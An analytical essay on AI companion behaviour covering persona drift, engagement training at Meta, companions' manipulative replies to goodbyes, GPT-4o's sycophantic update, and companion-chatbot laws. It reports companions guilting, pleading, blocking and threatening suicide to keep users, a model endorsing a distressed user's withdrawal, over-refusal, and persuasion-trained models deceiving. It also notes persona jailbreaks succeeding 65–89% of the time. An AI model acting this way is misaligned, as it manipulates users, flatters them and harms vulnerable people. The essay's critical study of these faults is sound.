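Here τ is the lowest position on the axis that the developer allows. If v has length one, τ is 5 and a reply's position is 2, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. In the best settings, the researchers applied the cap to 8 of the 64 layers in Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

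Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% when users tried to break the models' rules by assigning them a harmful persona, without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, these attacks succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third of attacks would still work after a 60% reduction. None of the models was among the most capable available even when the paper came out.

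A more basic problem for companions is that Dorota is meant to be some distance from the Assistant, so her position on the axis doesn't show whether she has drifted or is in character. Emotional conversation, one of the main causes of drift in these experiments, is also what many people want from a companion. Capping might make her safer but also give her the personality of a polite consultant, even if she still knew about bread. Her character might survive, because Qwen still played an insider-trading broker under the cap and only steered the user towards legal alternatives. But the tests for damage from capping did not measure role-play quality. A developer could instead calculate a direction for Dorota herself from replies that people had approved, and measure how far later replies depart from it.

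### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. *The Assistant Axis*, several of whose authors work at Anthropic, includes examples of how this can happen in open models. In one, a simulated user in distress told Llama that they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else. Llama's replies were cautious at first, but when the user spoke of leaving the world behind, they endorsed the idea. With capping, its replies treated the same messages as signs of serious distress. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it happens.

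An assistant can stray from its task even in a short conversation. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) found drift in 160 of 449 sessions with voice assistants for older adults, though sessions averaged only about ten replies from the assistant. Drift here means departing from the session's purpose, procedure or boundaries, not a change of personality. Boundary drift occurred in 37% of the episodes. In most types of session, drift was rare at the start and peaked in the later middle. But rates stayed low throughout in the two types that sound most like companionship, Social Wellness and Exploring Your Past, so intimate conversation doesn't always make an assistant stray.

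Safeguards can also become too strict. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that excessive safety, such as refusing harmless requests, increased during dialogues centred on the persona. Such refusals may make a companion seem suddenly cold to the user.

Regular reminders may help, but the evidence is thin. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* reported that periodic grounding lowered its main score, which measured confirmation, by 0.55 points compared with a control group. It found no difference between periodic grounding and framing the persona once. The reported p-value of 0.0078 equals 2/2⁸, the value this kind of test gives when all eight pairs differ in the same direction, so the result may well rest on only eight comparisons.

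### Can a fault pass for growth?

Nobody has worked out what share of a companion's unpredictability is deliberate, but it seems to depend on the kind of unpredictability. Developers intend most surface variation, since they choose to sample replies at random and to send unprompted messages. Most of the character change that researchers have measured looks like a fault, because the models were supposed to maintain a persona and didn't. Exceptions include pulse, the companion whose software prompts it to change on a schedule. Changes caused by updates are partly deliberate, since a firm decides to replace a model but probably doesn't decide how the replacement will affect each character.

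Some researchers are trying to distinguish character development from personality drift. *Beyond Static Persona Consistency* (2026) divides a character's psychology into long-term identity, medium-term stress and meaning, and short-term mood, so that a bad week doesn't have to count as a loss of identity. Its system improved consistency scores by 16–84%. However, the scores come from the same automated critic that the system uses to correct itself, so the gains may partly reflect output tailored to that critic.

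Users can mistake a fault for growth. Before Llama endorsed its distressed user's withdrawal from the world, it had said "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". To the user, this would have looked like a deepening bond, while measurements showed the model moving steadily away from its normal persona. Mirroring could be just as flattering, since a companion that gradually picks up its user's irony may seem to be growing closer to them, even though it would do the same with any user.

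Users may also make the opposite mistake. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees excused out-of-character replies as glitches, "because he's a digital entity". Zhang and Xie cite research in which people who received inconsistent replies came to see the AI as a mere machine. If users credit the character with the changes they like and blame the software for the rest, their reports won't reliably show which changes are faults.

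A developer with complete records could do better. Suppose that Dorota became tender in the month after the user's father died. The developer could replay that month many times on the same model, replacing the messages about the funeral with equally long ones about football. If she becomes tender anyway, the length of the conversation or something else in it is responsible. If she becomes tender only when the funeral is included, the change comes from something in the relationship, though it could still reflect the model's general tendency to soften when people are sad. The developer would then have to decide whether tenderness fits Dorota's character, and a persona file that describes her only as blunt and in mourning for her brother doesn't settle that.

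## Does training for engagement make a companion less reliable?

Developers also change companions deliberately by training them to be more engaging. Meta's published results suggest that this doesn't have to make a character worse at following its instructions. The greater danger seems to be that a companion learns to consistently do something its users would object to, such as making them feel guilty for leaving.

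### How Meta trained its characters

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, which the company built between January 2024 and April 2025 from its open model Llama 3.1. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight came after it. The cycle for a new version went roughly like this:

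1. Meta collects conversations with the current version, filters them for safety and privacy, and removes near-duplicates. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample.
2. Annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then choose the more engaging of two replies. In a separate task, they mildly challenge the character, tag replies that violate its description, and write a better one if both replies fail.
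3. Engineers train a reward model on the annotators' choices. They also train smaller models to predict what users will do, such as write again within ten minutes or press thumbs-up.
4. The software samples several replies to each of a fresh set of user messages and keeps the one with the highest score, if the score is high enough. The chat model learns to imitate these replies.
5. In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.
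6. The new version goes through a series of offline tests and then a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

The reward model in step 3 learns by minimising this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the score of a reply, and σ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the first reply. If Dorota's limerick scores one point more than her pun, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the limerick. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the limerick and 1.31 if the annotator chose the pun. Training reduces the loss by raising the scores of chosen replies relative to rejected ones.

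In training, Meta used only two of the predictions of users' behavior, whether the user would continue and whether they would press thumbs-up, and only to help select examples in step 4. Nie and colleagues considered these predictions unsafe for reinforcement learning. People tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when a character is likely to be thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained directly to get thumbs-up would learn to flatter.

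### Did engagement come at the expense of instructions?

Meta measured engagement by breadth and depth. Breadth is roughly the average share of days on which people used the characters, and depth is how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all. A version that drove away casual users could therefore raise depth without anyone writing more. The table shows the change in each measure, along with the win rate, which is how often a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old version's.

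| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' chats | Win rate, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

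Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth. In their table of results, seven raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both, and both gains were statistically significant for four of those six. Some of the increase also came from image generation, which Meta introduced with version 9. Nie and colleagues credit it with a 1.7% rise in breadth, which is that version's entire gain.

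Meanwhile, the characters got better at following instructions. Scores on IFEval, which tests compliance with instructions that software can check, rose from 59.2% for version 2 to 84.8% for version 7. The share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% for version 2 to 5.8% for version 8. This suggests that engagement and reliability are not simply opposed.

The original Llama model scored 87.5% on IFEval, so the improvement only recovered most of the ability that Meta's early versions had lost. Most of the gain came before the public launch, while annotators were tagging violations and rewriting bad replies. Meta was training for obedience as well as engagement, and a firm that trained only for engagement might get a different result. On a broader set of conversations, violations fell only from about 27% to 16%.

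The results after launch are a better argument against a simple trade-off. IFEval scores stayed between 81% and 87% while most new versions raised engagement, so the changes that made the characters more engaging did not make them noticeably worse at following this kind of instruction. But a "violation" here means something like the wrong tone or a refusal to discuss an appropriate topic. Meta describes its safety checks but does not include a rate of safety failures in its results for the 15 versions.

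### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12, from November 2024, had the highest win rate on users' conversations and was the only version to lose depth. This is reward over-optimisation. A reward model only estimates what people like, and its estimates are most accurate for replies like those it was trained on. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates exclamation marks because the lively replies in its data had more of them. At first, training makes Dorota livelier. Once she is about as lively as she can be, adding exclamation marks is the easiest way to raise her score, and users start to find her tiresome.

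Meta's reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to late September 2024 was tested on live chats from the following three months. It picked the reply that annotators preferred only 50–51% of the time, no better than chance. Retraining on newer data raised its accuracy to 63–67%.

After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The table doesn't support that limit very well. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful, and version 14 came after the team had adopted the limit. Version 12 differs from the others in the gap between its two win rates, which is 27 points, while the next largest gap is 11. The team also treats a large gap as a warning sign. That seems the more useful of the two rules, although one failure in eight is limited evidence for it.

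This mistake reduced engagement, so the A/B test caught it within a week. A version that increased engagement by making people feel guilty would have passed.

### Replies to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a companion before they close the app. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, Julian De Freitas says that for an app that makes money from engagement, this is "a moment that you are tempted to leverage". *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how often companions exploit that moment. GPT-4o, playing a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and judged whether the companion's reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

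Replies were manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps is 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Including it lowers the average to 31.2%.

These rates don't show that engagement training caused the manipulation. Chai, which has published its experiments in training chatbots to prolong conversations, had the lowest rate of the five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character that refuses to let the user go may do so because its creator wrote it that way.

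De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was worded differently in that experiment.

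| Reply to the goodbye | Later messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The widely quoted claim that manipulation raises engagement up to 14-fold is based on the increase from 0.23 to 3.60 messages. In absolute terms, people stayed about 80 seconds longer and wrote about 15 more words. They seem to have stayed out of curiosity or anger, since enjoyment did not explain the effect. In 250 of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

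The most effective reply, "Before you go", was also one of the least likely to make people want to quit. It did not significantly change their intention to quit, although the neutral reply used for comparison was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have made "Before you go" look better. A firm that chose between replies by A/B test would tend to keep "Before you go", even if nobody at the firm had decided to manipulate anyone. But the participants were new to the chatbot, and the researchers had told them to say goodbye. A regular user who gets this kind of reply every night may soon stop responding to it.

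### Companions that are hard to leave

A test with four pairs of messages can't show what happens in a long relationship. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. One woman's AI boyfriend used to block her during arguments. She used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay. When another woman tried to leave a Character.AI companion because he was possessive, he threatened to kill himself.

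Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their interviews are good evidence that people encounter such behavior but can't show what the designers intended. Six of the 16 participants used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and the companion that expressed worry about being abandoned by a student was ChatGPT. The companion that threatened suicide was a user's version of a mentally ill character from a book that the woman didn't know, so the threat may have fit its persona. A platform should still block such threats, whoever the character is. The arguments that led to a paywall are more suspicious because the firm profited directly from them, but a limit on free messages would have that effect even if nobody had planned the arguments.

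### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The clearest case of user approval distorting a model's behavior involves a general assistant rather than a companion. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an April update to GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had made several changes, including adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

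The GPT-4o update did well in offline tests, and the users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test results. It relied on the results and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The company's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

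OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it changed so much at once that it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed. But more controlled experiments point in the same direction. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded two small models only for changing a listener's beliefs. The models then used over 25% more misaligned strategies and produced more than four times as many fabrications per game. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that when models became slightly better at winning over simulated audiences, their deception also increased sharply.

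Even training for a friendlier tone may reduce reliability. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports this effect, although its instructions for making replies warmer required preserving every factual detail. This matters for companions because warmth is much of their appeal.

### Is this unpredictable, or predictably bad?

A suicide threat certainly surprises the person who receives it, but most of this conduct is easy for a tester to predict. Although nobody can say which goodbye will lead to a plea, anyone can measure how often it happens. If each reply is independent, saying goodbye 20 times on Chai gives a 94% chance of at least one manipulative reply, and saying it five times on PolyBuzz gives a 99% chance.

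If a companion pleads with users and its developer has no rule against pleading, the fault is the missing rule, not unreliability. Meta's Version 12 was a failure of prediction, because the reward model favored replies that left people less engaged. The GPT-4o update falls between these two cases, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy as a risk for some time but did not measure it before releasing the model.

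OpenAI has since promised to treat problems of behavior and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar rule for Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Ash's developers test up to three new system prompts at a time. They first reject any that do worse on tests of safety or sycophancy, then adopt whichever of the rest most improves the share of users who return the next day. Such a rule can work well, but only against faults that someone has thought to test for. A message such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" would probably pass, because it is neither dangerous nor flattering.

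### Why training makes replies more alike

Preference training can also make a companion more predictable by narrowing what it says. Developers usually penalise a model for straying too far from its earlier behavior while it pursues reward. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result, which in slightly different notation is:

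p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here y is a reply, r is its reward, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose Dorota's model produces limericks and puns equally often before training, and 55% of annotators prefer the limericks. The difference in reward is then log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With λ at 0.1, 88% of the model's jokes will be limericks after training. With λ at 0.01, practically all of them will be, although nearly half of the annotators preferred puns. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1. Real training may stop well short of the optimum this formula describes, but it still shifts the model toward the jokes most annotators prefer.

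Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 replies to each prompt and calculated how many substantially different replies these amounted to. For creative writing, the number fell from 6.9 before post-training to about 2.6 after it. The vocabulary became more varied, so the finished models wrote much the same stories in different words. An AI judge still preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time.

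Training before the preference stage can also reduce variety. One line of Olmo models lost 62% of its variety, averaged over all tasks, when it was trained to imitate the answers of two other models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can instead end up more varied than the human writing they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the data.

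Researchers also disagree about how similar different firms' models have become. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 models and found that the 50 most similar replies to an open-ended question came from about eight different models on average. If models are this similar, a user who is bored with one companion may find its replacement familiar. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the measured similarity exists because the replies answer the same question. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more diverse.

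A more serious loss for companions would be the ability to play different characters. Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of various cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. The models came to favour that side by default and became worse at arguing for the other side when told to. This was mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched the instruction, and further training in recognition restored much of the ability. The study covered values rather than personalities, but a model that has learned to be agreeable may have similar trouble playing someone as blunt as Dorota. Meta's results suggest that a developer can prevent this by also training for faithfulness to the character.

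Meta's characters picked up shared habits. At one point, "OMG" appeared in about 4% of replies and "mind blown" in about 3%, regardless of which character was speaking. Engineers cut such phrases by 60%, partly by removing them from the training conversations. Correcting only the reward model might not have been enough. When the team hid emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages.

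### Adding variety from outside the model

Raising the temperature does little to restore variety that training has removed. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to choose evenly among several options, they picked the same one more than 94% of the time. In some cases, the favorite's score was more than 14 points ahead. Even at a temperature of 2, an option that far behind would come up less than once for every thousand times the favorite did. The Reddit user who wanted a companion to generate random numbers for its mood and sleep might therefore have gotten the same mood every day, and would have done better to roll dice and type in the results.

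Developers can make a companion less predictable by choosing between models at random, as Chai did. In version 10, Meta let its characters send pictures users hadn't requested, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for the version's 2.1% rise in engagement breadth.

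## Are unpredictable rewards manipulative, and do laws restrict them?

Unpredictable rewards become manipulative when a firm hides their pattern from users and tunes it to keep them coming back. Unpredictability alone is not enough, since card games and detective novels also offer unpredictable rewards. The companion laws of New York and California, both in force, do not restrict firms from hiding and tuning rewards in this way. Several other states have passed laws that will restrict the practice from 2027, but mainly for minors.

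### Where the idea comes from

A variable reward comes at unpredictable times or after an unpredictable number of actions. The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied how rats and pigeons worked for food under different rules, called schedules of reinforcement. On a fixed-ratio schedule, a pigeon gets food after, say, every tenth peck. On a variable-ratio schedule, it gets food after ten pecks on average, but sometimes after two and sometimes after thirty. Pigeons on this schedule peck fast and rarely pause, because any peck may bring food. On a variable-interval schedule, the first peck after an unpredictable delay earns the food. Pecking faster earns little extra food, so the birds peck steadily but more slowly. A slot machine works much like a variable-ratio schedule.

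Psychologists often describe learning from rewards with a simple rule:

V_new = V + a(r − V)

V is the reward someone expects, r is the reward they get, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The prediction error, r − V, is positive for a pleasant surprise and negative for a disappointment.

Suppose Dorota sends her user one affectionate message every evening. He comes to expect it, V settles at 1, and the error shrinks to zero. Now suppose her software tosses a coin each evening and sends either two affectionate messages or none. The average is still one per evening, but the errors continue. With a = 0.2, four evenings might go like this:

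| Evening | Messages (r) | Expected (V) | Error (r − V) | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | +1.00 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.20 | −1.20 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.77 | +1.23 | 1.01 |

The user can learn that he gets about one message an evening on average, but he can't predict the next toss. However long this goes on, he will keep getting about one message more or less than he expects each evening.

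The rule explains why the surprise lasts, but not why the user would keep coming back. Good and bad surprises cancel out, so he expects no more from this Dorota than from the steady one. When rewards stop, animals used to unpredictable rewards usually keep trying longer than animals that got one every time. The rule doesn't predict this either, since V would fall by a fifth per evening in both cases. A more likely explanation is that the change is harder to notice after unpredictable rewards. If the steady Dorota stops sending affectionate messages, her user knows after one evening that something has changed. With the coin, any given run of five evenings has a 1 in 32 chance of having no affectionate messages, so he might check for a week before drawing a conclusion.

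### Which companion features fit

A feature works like one of Skinner's variable schedules only if the value of what users get varies and getting it depends on something they do. Surface variation often doesn't change the value. If a limerick and a pun please Dorota's user equally, the reward is the same even though he can't predict which he will get.

The button that asks for a different reply best fits a variable-ratio schedule, although random sampling produces that schedule without anyone planning it. If one reply in ten is delightful, a user who keeps pressing until he gets one will need ten presses on average, and has a 35% chance of finding none in the first ten. Chai's reward models probably weaken the effect, because they remove the worst replies. They still improved retention, so a company can improve retention without making rewards more erratic.

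Unprompted messages are a weaker example of unpredictable reward than they seem. California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for a vote on a bill on companion chatbots, describes chatbots that write "I miss you" to inactive users to make them feel guilty enough to return. A user who keeps opening the app in case such a message has arrived is on a variable-interval schedule, in which checking is rewarded after unpredictable waits. But a phone notification makes checking unnecessary, and a message that a timer sends after a period of silence rewards staying away. If these messages work, it is probably because of guilt or affection rather than timing.

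Some apps show an affection level that rises as the user chats. The reward is predictable if each message earns a fixed number of points, and variable if the app adds random bonuses.

Unpredictable affection is the most troubling case, because affection is what many users came for. The woman in Chen and Hiniker's study whose AI boyfriend blocked her during arguments could not know how many messages it would take to win him back. Whether or not anyone designed it that way, she was on a variable-ratio reward schedule in a paid service.

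No published experiment seems to change only the timing of a companion's rewards while keeping their total the same. Chai's experiments did not isolate timing, and each person in the farewell study received only one reply to a goodbye, too few to form a reward schedule. The claim that companions hook people the way slot machines do is therefore based on analogy with animal experiments, gambling and social media.

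The analogy is reasonable but loose. A slot machine pays in money, and its player does nothing but pull for the next payout. Likes on social media come from other people, so they tell users something about what those people think of them. Someone talking to Dorota may enjoy the conversation even on an evening without affection. A firm could test the effect by comparing how often users open the app with the steady Dorota and with the coin-tossing one, keeping the number of affectionate messages the same in both groups. The test would expose customers to a suspected cause of compulsive use, so the firm ought to ask them first.

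### Does the comparison with fiction and games excuse it?

People often ask for uncertainty. Readers of detective novels want the murderer concealed, and poker depends on hidden cards. A user who deliberately picks a moody character has agreed to something similar, and it would be odd to forbid Dorota a plot twist that any novelist may use.

But agreeing to uncertain events is different from agreeing to a hidden schedule. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the firm explaining what it does. A reader loses nothing by learning that a chapter ends on a cliffhanger to keep people reading. But if Dorota's user learned that she is cold on Tuesdays because people send more messages on Wednesdays, her warmth on Wednesday would probably mean much less to him, since he had thought it was a response to something he said. The design works only while he misunderstands it, which is a good reason to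 call it manipulative even though he is an adult.

Human friends are unpredictable too, but their moods don't normally follow a schedule that someone has optimised to bring us back, and we would think badly of a friend whose moods did. It is harder to judge a firm that never intended such a schedule and just kept whichever version won an A/B test. I think the lack of intent stops being an excuse once the firm understands why that version won.

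An AI companion's unpredictable reward schedule may be honestly disclosed and still do harm. Gamblers know that slot machines are random, and some still cannot stop. Unlike a novel, a companion has no set ending and can adjust what comes next to one user's habits. If disclosure doesn't prevent harm, a limit on time or spending would help more than another notice.

The defence is much weaker for children. A ten-year-old can enjoy a frightening story, and a parent can read it first. But neither can see an app's reward schedule, and a child who reads a notice about it may not understand what it means for a company to deliberately shape their habits. This supports banning such schedules for children, but not banning suspense. There is less agreement about adults. Participants in the Stanford workshop that Linthicum helped to organise disagreed about where legitimate protection of adults becomes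 paternalism.

### The clause that California dropped

Early drafts of California's companion law restricted variable rewards. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) reproduces the bill's successive versions. The first required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving minors rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", which matches Skinner's variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules. Later drafts extended the rule to users of all ages. A committee analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243*, calls the practice by its psychological name, a "variable reinforcement schedule".

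The clause did not define "rewards", so a court would have had to decide whether a compliment was one. The same sentence required operators to take reasonable steps against "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Read literally, that could cover almost any improvement, since making Dorota funnier encourages people to use the app more.

Legislators deleted the whole sentence in the amendments of September 4, 2025, and the deletion attracted little attention. A later California Legislature analysis lists narrower notices, the loss of independent audits, and new exemptions for video games and smart speakers, but not the loss of the reward clause. None of the four objections it quotes from the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that withdrew its support over the changes, concerns the clause either. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, but their quoted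 complaints are about its broad definition of a companion and its private lawsuits, so they don't explain the deletion.

The remaining provisions mostly concern disclosure and crisis response. The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires an operator to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and to have a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Users whom the operator knows to be minors must also get a reminder every three hours to take a break, and the operator must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

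Breaches of these duties are fairly easy to prove. For example, a screen recording can show that a reminder never appeared. The annual reports due from July 2027 will be less informative, because operators have to count how often they referred users to crisis services. An earlier draft of the law would have made them count how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide.

### What the other laws cover

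| Law | Applies from | Treatment of unpredictable rewards | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2, 2025 | Not named; bans harmful manipulation | National authorities |
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | None | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Clause deleted | Injured users |
| China, Interim Measures | July 15, 2026 | Not named; bans inducing dependence | Regulators |
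| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Restricted for minors, along with predictable ones | Injured users |
| Colorado, HB26-1263 | January 1, 2027 | Restricted for minors | Attorney general |
| Idaho, SB 1297 | July 1, 2027 | Points and similar rewards banned for minors | Attorney general |

New York's law is narrower than California's. It prohibits offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm (Counsel Stack, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2026), and it requires notices that the user is not talking to a human. An investigator could test the protocol by sending a message that mentions suicidal thoughts or self-harm from a trial account. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

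*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed companion laws by September 2026. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. All but New York's and Rhode Island's include extra duties towards minors, and those duties generally include measures against manipulative ways of increasing engagement, such as points or rewards.

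### Points, praise and proof

The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) comes closest to Skinner's vocabulary. An operator that knows or is reasonably certain that a user is a minor may not provide "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent to encourage more engagement. The attorney general can seek $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, or actual damages if those are greater. PolicyRisk's *Nebraska LB525* describes the same ban in Nebraska, also from July 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), a federal bill that has not become law, uses nearly identical words.

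The Idaho rule would be easy to avoid. An app could give a child ten points at noon every day, because that interval is predictable. Dorota's affection probably isn't a "similar reward" to points, so the coin-tossing schedule may be legal too. The law also exempts chatbots inside video games, where random rewards are common, if they stick to the game and avoid subjects such as mental health.

It is also unclear whether the rewards must be unpredictable to the child or to the developer. Software that awards a bonus after 3, 11 and then 5 messages may be following a fixed list that its developer knows. Given the rule's purpose, the child's point of view should probably decide, but the text doesn't settle it. Outsiders could use test accounts to show that the intervals are irregular, but proving intent would probably require internal messages, design documents or A/B test results, which regulators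 can demand. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from engagement.

The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties. If an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against a system of "rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behavior or maximise time spent, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise". Praise and affection can therefore count, and nobody has to prove that the schedule was random. The system must still be meant for one of those purposes, so a compliment in an ordinary conversation should be allowed. This seems the better rule, because the firm's purpose in giving rewards matters more than their timing.

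Oregon also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from answering a minor's goodbye with simulated loneliness or distress. An investigator could say goodbye a few hundred times from a minor's account and count how often the companion responds this way, as De Freitas and colleagues did with adult-style conversations. One such response would not prove a breach, since the law only requires reasonable measures, but a rate above 50% would be hard to defend. The law's definition of a companion includes asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, so a firm might try to escape the law by making its companion wait until the user raises such topics.

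Colorado's rule on rewards is less certain. The April version of *House Bill 26-1263* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) contained the Idaho wording about unpredictable intervals. The official summary of the enacted law, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), describes a ban on giving minors points or rewards to encourage engagement and doesn't mention intervals. The law may still contain that wording, because the summary printed with the April version also left it out.

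Colorado's attorney general has also proposed rules for judging whether an operator took reasonable measures against simulated emotional dependence. According to Tobey and colleagues, the factors include how well the operator tested and monitored its product, fixed problems and documented the work. Such rules would favor firms that can predict their companions' behavior.

Two other states use different tests. Washington restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors, and IAPP's *A view from DC* gives the example of a companion that asks for gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship. Connecticut forbids offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. That standard is hard to meet for a system that samples its replies at random, because a companion that produces such an interaction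 once in ten thousand conversations is still capable of it.

California may legislate on this again. According to the tracker in Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, the governor vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025, and two more bills to protect minors from manipulative features each passed one house of the legislature in 2026.

### China and the European Union

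China's rules apply to adults as well as children. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 10 forbids providers from making addiction, dependence or psychological control a goal of the service. Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. Article 19 requires a provider to stop when the user asks to leave and forbids it from using further conversation to hold them back, which seems to cover messages such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing".

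None of the articles mentions variable rewards, so a regulator would have to argue that a particular reward schedule induces dependence. How hard that would be depends on the reading of Article 8. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists excessive catering to users, inducing dependence and undermining real relationships as alternatives. In City-Yuwa's translation, the provider caters excessively to users, thereby induces dependence, and damages their relationships, so a regulator would have to show all three.

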